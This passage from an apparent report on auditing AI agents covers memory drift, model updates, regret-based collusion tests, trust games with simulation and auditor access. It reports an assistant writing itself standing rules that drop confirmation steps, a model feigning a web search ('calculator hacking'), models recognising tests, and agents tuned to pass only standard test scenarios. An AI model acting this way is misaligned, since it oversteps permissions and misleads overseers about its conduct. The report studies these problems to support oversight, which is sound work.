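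Outside testers may find this harder because they often have only conversations with another company's model. Li and colleagues found that each model family leaves recognisable traces in a conversation, and that these traces remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test.

### Agents that change after the test

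Even an accurate measurement describes the agent only as it was during the test, and the agent's memory is one source of later change. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps notes between sessions about its user, its instructions and how to use its tools. They ran it on four different language models through simulated 24-turn chats about everyday tasks. The routine chats contained no attacks, but the assistant often turned a one-off request into a standing rule, for example that it needn't ask for confirmation.

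Xu and colleagues scored the edits to these notes by how much they loosened limits on permission, tool use and independent action. The worst possible edit to a single core file scores 9. Edits from routine chats averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model, and edits from chats with one planted malicious instruction scored about the same, between 3.7 and 7.1.

The routine chats were built around patterns likely to cause such changes, including gradual erosion of confirmation, so the scores probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Chats developed from real users' conversations scored lower, though still above zero for every model. The scores also measure what the assistant wrote down rather than what it did afterwards. When seven people reviewed 40 of the edits, the scoring caught 87% of those most reviewers considered risky, but often flagged edits they considered minor.

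A deployer can keep the agent closer to the tested version by having other models check each edit to its notes. The strictest setup reduced the average score to 0.14 or less. It also reversed about half or more of the harmless edits, so the agent would lose much of the memory that makes it useful.

Updates can also change behaviour. Affonso found that successive models from one company can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models. They can't separate the causes, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during that time.

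Frequent updates make it hard to collect a large enough sample of any one version of an agent. If an agent provides 100 relevant observations a week, it takes 15 weeks to collect the 1,500 needed to estimate p. If the developer updates the agent every month, the estimate averages over about four versions and may not match any of them.

New tools can allow behaviour that no earlier test could have shown. OpenAI found "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, where the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. It could not have done this without a browser. New tools also change what people ask an agent to do. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as evidence that forecasts will hold when a model gains substantially new abilities to act.

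### Do worst-case bounds describe typical agents?

One objection to the theoretical limits is that they describe unusual systems, and Srivastava accepts that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden conditions. Most agents that behave well in thousands of varied situations probably behave similarly in the next one, and a forecaster who assumed the worst about every untested condition could never approve an agent.

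The best evidence for the reply is that OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates it later measured. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21 if they had copied the technical environment perfectly, leaving changes in what users asked as the only source of error. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. So past use seems to be a good guide to future rates of known misbehaviour in ordinary chat.

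However, that accuracy is partly due to how little the rates changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better in 11 of all 20 categories. Looking only at categories where the rate changed by at least half, it was better in 8 of 11. Typical behaviour is also no guide to very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

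The reply is least convincing when counterparts can gain from finding an agent's weaknesses, because chance then no longer determines how often a condition occurs in use. Suppose a sales agent gives a $20 discount to anyone who makes a particular complaint, and one test customer in 1,000 happens to make it. The tester would estimate a cost of two cents per customer. If customers tell each other about the discount and half of them start making the complaint, the cost rises to $10 per customer, although the agent's policy hasn't changed.

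## What auditors without full model access can measure

Outside auditors rarely have all the access that the company running an agent has, and the kind of access they get can matter more than the amount. For instance, a huge log of ordinary use may contain no defections, but an auditor who can interact with the agent can stage some.

### Kinds of access

Proposals for AI audits usually grade access by how much of the model's internals an auditor can see. Grey-box access adds some internal information to black-box access, such as the probability of each possible output, and white-box access includes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This scale leaves out the record of what the agent and its counterparts did over repeated interactions.

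| The auditor has | Can compute | Can't compute |
|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour, such as posted prices | Average rates of visible actions | Payoffs, regret, or responses to private events |
| Transcripts from the operator | Cooperation rates after each outcome that occurred, drift, and regret if the operator logged the right data | Responses to situations that never arose |
| Black-box access | Responses to staged situations, including a memory-one agent's four probabilities and the payoff limits that follow from them | How often those situations arise in use |
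| A copy to run, with its memory and tools | Responses from any saved state, drift at a large backlog, payoffs between copies | How real counterparts behave |
| The weights | Exact output probabilities, internal activity | Long-run outcomes, without the agent's memory and tools and a description of its counterparts |

More access to the model doesn't make up for missing records. An auditor can calculate a pricing agent's regret from the right transcripts without seeing the model, but can't calculate it from the model's weights without sales data. However, the operator may choose which transcripts to hand over. Sampling transcripts at random from the full log solves this problem only if the auditor can check that the log is complete.

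### A regret test for pricing algorithms

The most developed audit based on transcripts checks for collusion between pricing algorithms. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that each seller log a few numbers per round and that a regulator test the log. This would go beyond current American law, under which courts look for evidence of communication, so two algorithms that learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages generally don't break the law.

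In the main example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per unit, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Buyers choose whichever product leaves them better off, or neither. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.66 instead, both earn more.

The test uses *calibrated regret*, another name for the swap regret described earlier. Let x_t(p) be the share of buyers in round t who would buy at price p, and let c be the seller's cost. A remapping σ replaces each price with another, as in "whenever I charged 0.60, I should have charged 0.50". Over T rounds, calibrated regret is

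R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ E[(σ(p) − c) × x_t(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x_t(p)],

where the average E is over the prices that the algorithm might have drawn in that round.

Suppose the first seller always charges 0.60, its rival always charges 0.65, and prices come in steps of 0.05. The buyers' behaviour then gives the following profits per round:

| First seller's price | Share who buy | Profit if cost is 0.10 | Profit if cost is 0.25 |
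|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.1097 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.1166 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1186 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1155 |

The seller's true cost is 0.10, and it would gain 0.006 a round by charging 0.50 instead, so its calibrated regret is 0.006. Its price is 20% above the competitive price, but its regret is less than 4% of its profit. A regulator therefore has to measure regret very precisely to notice a large overcharge.

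Regret works as a test for collusion because colluding sellers pass up the immediate gain from undercutting each other. The regret calculation leaves out the retaliation that would follow, as it does for two tit-for-tat players. A regulator who wants firms to compete has good reason to ignore that retaliation. But two agents that successfully share a common resource could fail the same test, so low regret isn't a general measure of good conduct.

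External regret, which compares the seller's record with a single fixed price, would be too lenient a test. Hartline and colleagues suppose that the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, its rival's price. This earns about 0.178 a round, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best single price, so its external regret isn't positive. But it would earn 0.191 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66.

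The problem doesn't depend on private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller manipulates another that uses a common type of no-regret algorithm. Both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both sellers' external regret shrinks to zero. This couldn't happen if both had vanishing calibrated regret. The regulator has to test both sellers, however, because a manipulator can also lead a seller with low calibrated regret to charge high prices, in which case the manipulator fails the test.

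### The test step by step

The seller's transcript must contain three things for each round: the probability with which the algorithm would have chosen each price, the price it actually posted, and the sales at that price. The regulator doesn't need the source code, the rivals' prices or the seller's exact cost. The 2024 test then works as follows:

1. Estimate sales at every price. For the posted price, divide the observed sales by the probability of choosing that price, and count sales at all other prices as zero for that round. If a seller posts a price 5% of the time and 40% of buyers accept it, the estimate is 8 in one round out of 20 and 0 in the others, which correctly averages 0.4.
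2. Assume a cost. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised estimated profit the most, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat this for every cost that the regulator considers possible, and keep the lowest total. This is the seller's *plausible* regret.
4. Add a margin of error, which is larger if the seller rarely tries some prices. The seller passes if the result is at most twice the target regret r.

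With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will probably pass, and one whose plausible regret is at least 2r will probably fail. Let k be the number of price levels, P the highest price, π the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and 1 − α the required confidence. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

For ten price levels up to 1, a target of 0.05, 95% confidence and a 1% minimum probability, T is about 6.8 billion. Even then, the seller in the table would pass because its regret is only 0.006.

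A seller whose algorithm doesn't try every price can make itself auditable by setting some prices at random. Hartline and colleagues prove that this raises regret by at most kπ. In the example kπ is 0.10, twice the target, so the seller would want to randomize less, and the test would then need even more data. The formula for the number of rounds is a worst-case guarantee, and a test may need far fewer in practice. Still, the 2025 paper says the data requirement makes the method best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

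A language-model agent that negotiates prices in words does not produce a list of price probabilities that an operator could log. The operator could estimate these probabilities by restoring the agent's exact state before each offer and running it many times. In 1,000 runs, a price with a probability of 1% would appear about ten times. Doing this for every offer would take a lot of compute, and an outside auditor could do it only with a copy of the agent and its saved memory.

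### Prices the seller never tries

Sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version of the test therefore lets them give some prices a probability of zero. For a price the seller would never have chosen in a given round, the regulator assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price the seller might have chosen. If there is no such price, the regulator assumes that every buyer would have bought. The result is the *pessimistic* regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

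Hartline and colleagues prove that no test can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers whose regret doesn't vanish. But an honest seller can fail it too. Suppose the seller in the table always charges 0.50, its best price. The regulator has no evidence about sales at 0.45, so it assumes that everyone would buy at that price, for a profit of 0.35 a round. The seller's pessimistic regret is then at least 0.17, although its true regret is zero. To pass, the seller has to try some low prices.

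If the probabilities are unavailable, the regulator can use how often the seller posted each price in a recent window, as long as the algorithm changes its pricing slowly. Hartline and colleagues leave open how to check from the data whether it does.

### When the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs

The last column of the table shows how an overcharging seller can pass. If its cost were 0.25, 0.60 would be the best price and its regret would be zero. The same price is the best on this grid for any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. Even a regulator who knows that the cost is between 0.05 and 0.15 has to allow for 0.15, which halves the seller's regret to 0.003.

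Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning algorithms. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the two sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A regulator who used a regret threshold of 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.30 possible would pass the seller.

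These comparisons leave out the margin of error. If the algorithms spread their 1% of exploration evenly over the 19 prices, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, but profit can't exceed 1 per round. The full test would therefore fail every seller, even honest ones. The simulation is good evidence that uncertainty about costs can hide overcharging, but it doesn't show that the full test is practical at this scale.

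Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, and that outside suppliers of pricing software log the costs that sellers enter. This would help against an algorithm that overcharges despite having the right cost, but not against a seller who enters a false one.

The verdict also covers only one run. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and happens to run the competitive one. The seller passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues defend this on the grounds that sellers should be judged by what they did, and argue that observable data can't support a verdict on the algorithm itself. This seriously limits the verdict's use in forecasting, since the next run may use the other algorithm.

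### Auditing by covariance

*Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) proposes a much simpler statistic for algorithms that manage money. An auditor records the algorithm's decisions and the costs of the available options, then calculates the covariance between them, which measures how much the two move together. Regret here means the expected cost of the algorithm's decisions minus that of the decision with the lowest average cost.

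For any two random quantities, the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Subtracting the cost of the best decision gives

regret per period = covariance(costs, decisions) + average costs × (average decision − best decision).

The last term is the *bias*. If the bias is zero and each period's costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, total regret equals the sum of the covariances.

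The bias term can contain all of the regret. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses each day between supplier A, who charges 4 on average, and supplier B, who charges 6. An agent that always buys from B overpays by an average of 2 a day, but its covariance is zero because its decision never changes. An agent that tosses a coin overpays by an average of 1 a day and also has a covariance of zero. Aldridge's correction for bias requires a good estimate of the best decision. An auditor who has that estimate and knows every option's cost can calculate the overpayment directly.

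Aldridge applies the theory to about 21 million daily observations of American stocks from 2016 to 2025. The reported covariances are calculated from stock returns, not from the recorded decisions of any AI system. For 21 days in 2016, for example, the figure of 312.9 is the variance of daily returns, 3.86², multiplied by 21. The formula gives this value for a hypothetical trader whose position always equals the day's return.

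The covariance method requires the costs of options the algorithm didn't choose, which are easy to get for shares but usually not for private negotiations. Hartline and colleagues' test estimates these costs instead, but requires far more data. Aldridge also suggests using covariance in repeated games, but there the costs may depend on the agent's past decisions, because a counterpart can respond to the agent's last move.

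### When counterparts can test the agent themselves

A customer or business partner may also test an agent before dealing with it. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, ask whether this makes cooperation easier. In their example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

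| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without a test, the robot would gain by defecting, so Alice walks out. If she can pay 2 for a simulation that reveals exactly what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium that benefits both her and Bob. Bob submits a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without checking. On average, she earns 17.6 and he earns 20.

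Black-box tests usually reveal only probabilities, because the robot may choose its final move at random. Bob can then submit a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time (100/120), just often enough for Alice to trust it after testing it. Her expected gain from trusting this robot is zero, so she can't recover the cost of the test and has no reason to run it. The only equilibrium is again for her to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's move before responding, and never picks a response when another would be better for both players, then learning the probabilities doesn't create an equilibrium that benefits both.

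Giving Alice a safer alternative can help. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. She and Bob then each get 10 if it cooperates, while she gets −25 and he gets 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially. If it cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust, which lowers Bob's payoff. In one equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and an always-defecting one otherwise. Alice simulates 31% of the time and trusts partially without simulating the rest of the time. She earns about 3.4 and he earns about 17.2, so both do better than if she walks out.

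Kovařík and colleagues also find benefits in some games where the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. Learning only the probabilities can be better than learning the exact action. For example, if Bob has to protect his profits with a random password, an exact simulation would reveal the password to Alice, so he would refuse to deal with her.

A certification rule could help in the basic game by fixing Alice's response in advance. If she could commit to dealing only with robots that cooperate at least 95% of the time, Bob would do best to submit one that cooperates exactly 95% of the time. Alice would then earn 14 and Bob 24, before the cost of the test. The benefit comes from the commitment as much as from the measurement, so an audit that nobody has to act on may change very little.

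### What auditors are entitled to see

In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters in The Jerusalem Post). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

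The published commitments don't give auditors a right to any particular data, whether transcripts, a running copy of the model or its weights, so what auditors can measure will depend on the contract each company signs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Private auditors can't invoke this power. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models that pose systemic risks, including the models' written reasoning, where available, and the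 versions with the fewest safeguards. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

These European provisions mainly concern the model, but calculating several of the statistics also requires records of its dealings with others. The Commission can demand further information to check compliance, which might include such records. However, they often belong to the business that deploys the agent, not the model's developer. For example, a bank's negotiating agent may run on another company's model and keep its notes on the bank's own servers.

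### Can black-box access support assurance?

Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing algorithms on simulated inputs, because a pricing algorithm can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could try, and the real ones may differ from those the regulator expects. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The lower bounds for black-box testing and models' ability to recognise tests strengthen this objection. Supporters of deeper access add that examining a model's weights and internal activity may reveal problems that its outputs don't.

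Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of inspecting the code. Inspection requires costly expert work and may expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code gives little information about its behaviour. Their audit avoids these problems by relying on data from actual use. Aldridge argues that auditors can measure performance from inputs and outputs alone. OpenAI's fairly accurate forecasts for chat didn't rely on the model's internals either.

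Black-box tests can support a claim such as "after a staged defection, this agent cooperated in 18% to 22% of cases", but not "this agent never betrays a partner", because they can't cover every situation. Access to the weights doesn't currently settle the second claim either, since nobody can derive a large model's long-run behaviour from its weights. An auditor with limited access would do better to ask for black-box access and a random sample of transcripts, and to check the test results and transcripts against each other.

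### Gaming a published statistic

Once companies know which number an auditor will calculate, they can train their agents to score well on it. Volkswagen is a precedent: its diesel cars ran cleanly in emissions tests but not on the road. A developer could similarly train an agent to be forgiving only in the standard test scenarios.

Statistics from actual dealings are harder to game in this way. To lower its true calibrated regret, a seller has to choose prices closer to its best replies, which is what the regulator wants. But Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can still act as if their costs were higher than they are, or ignore information that would have led them to charge less. They consider this acceptable because a regulator can't know what a human seller is thinking either. This defence is weaker if one software company supplies many competing sellers and sets the assumed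 cost for all of them.

In the trust game, Bob chose the lowest cooperation rate that Alice would accept, and a company could likewise design its agents to just meet a published threshold. Regulators should not expect agents to do much better than the threshold requires, so they should set it at a level they would be content to see everywhere.

Keeping the statistic secret is probably unrealistic, but auditors can keep the test scenarios secret and change them regularly. They can also compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. For example, the agent from the last section defects after 0.5% of cooperative moves in tests and 2% in use. An auditor would need data from both settings to notice this difference. With 1,500 relevant rounds from each, the difference would be almost four times its standard error, so the auditor would probably notice it.

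### What an audit report would have to state

A finding that a pricing agent "does not collude" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to use it. For an audit based on calibrated regret, the report would have to state:

- which version of the agent the auditor examined, with which memory, tools and instructions, and over what dates
- what data the auditor received, who selected them, and how the auditor checked that the log was complete
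- the estimated regret with its margin of error, the pass mark, and how large an overcharge could still pass
- the range of costs the auditor considered possible, the evidence for that range, and the result at each end of it
- which prices the agent rarely or never tried, and what the auditor assumed about sales at those prices
- which rivals the agent faced, and whether the auditor tested them too

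An audit based on cooperation probabilities would report how many observations were used to estimate each probability, counting staged and natural situations separately, and the evidence that the agent reacts only to the previous round.

If the report also makes a forecast, it has to give a range instead of a single figure. It also has to specify the outcome, counterparts and horizon, as does any claim that a summary is sufficient. The report should state who is responsible for telling the auditor about changes that would invalidate the forecast, such as a model update.
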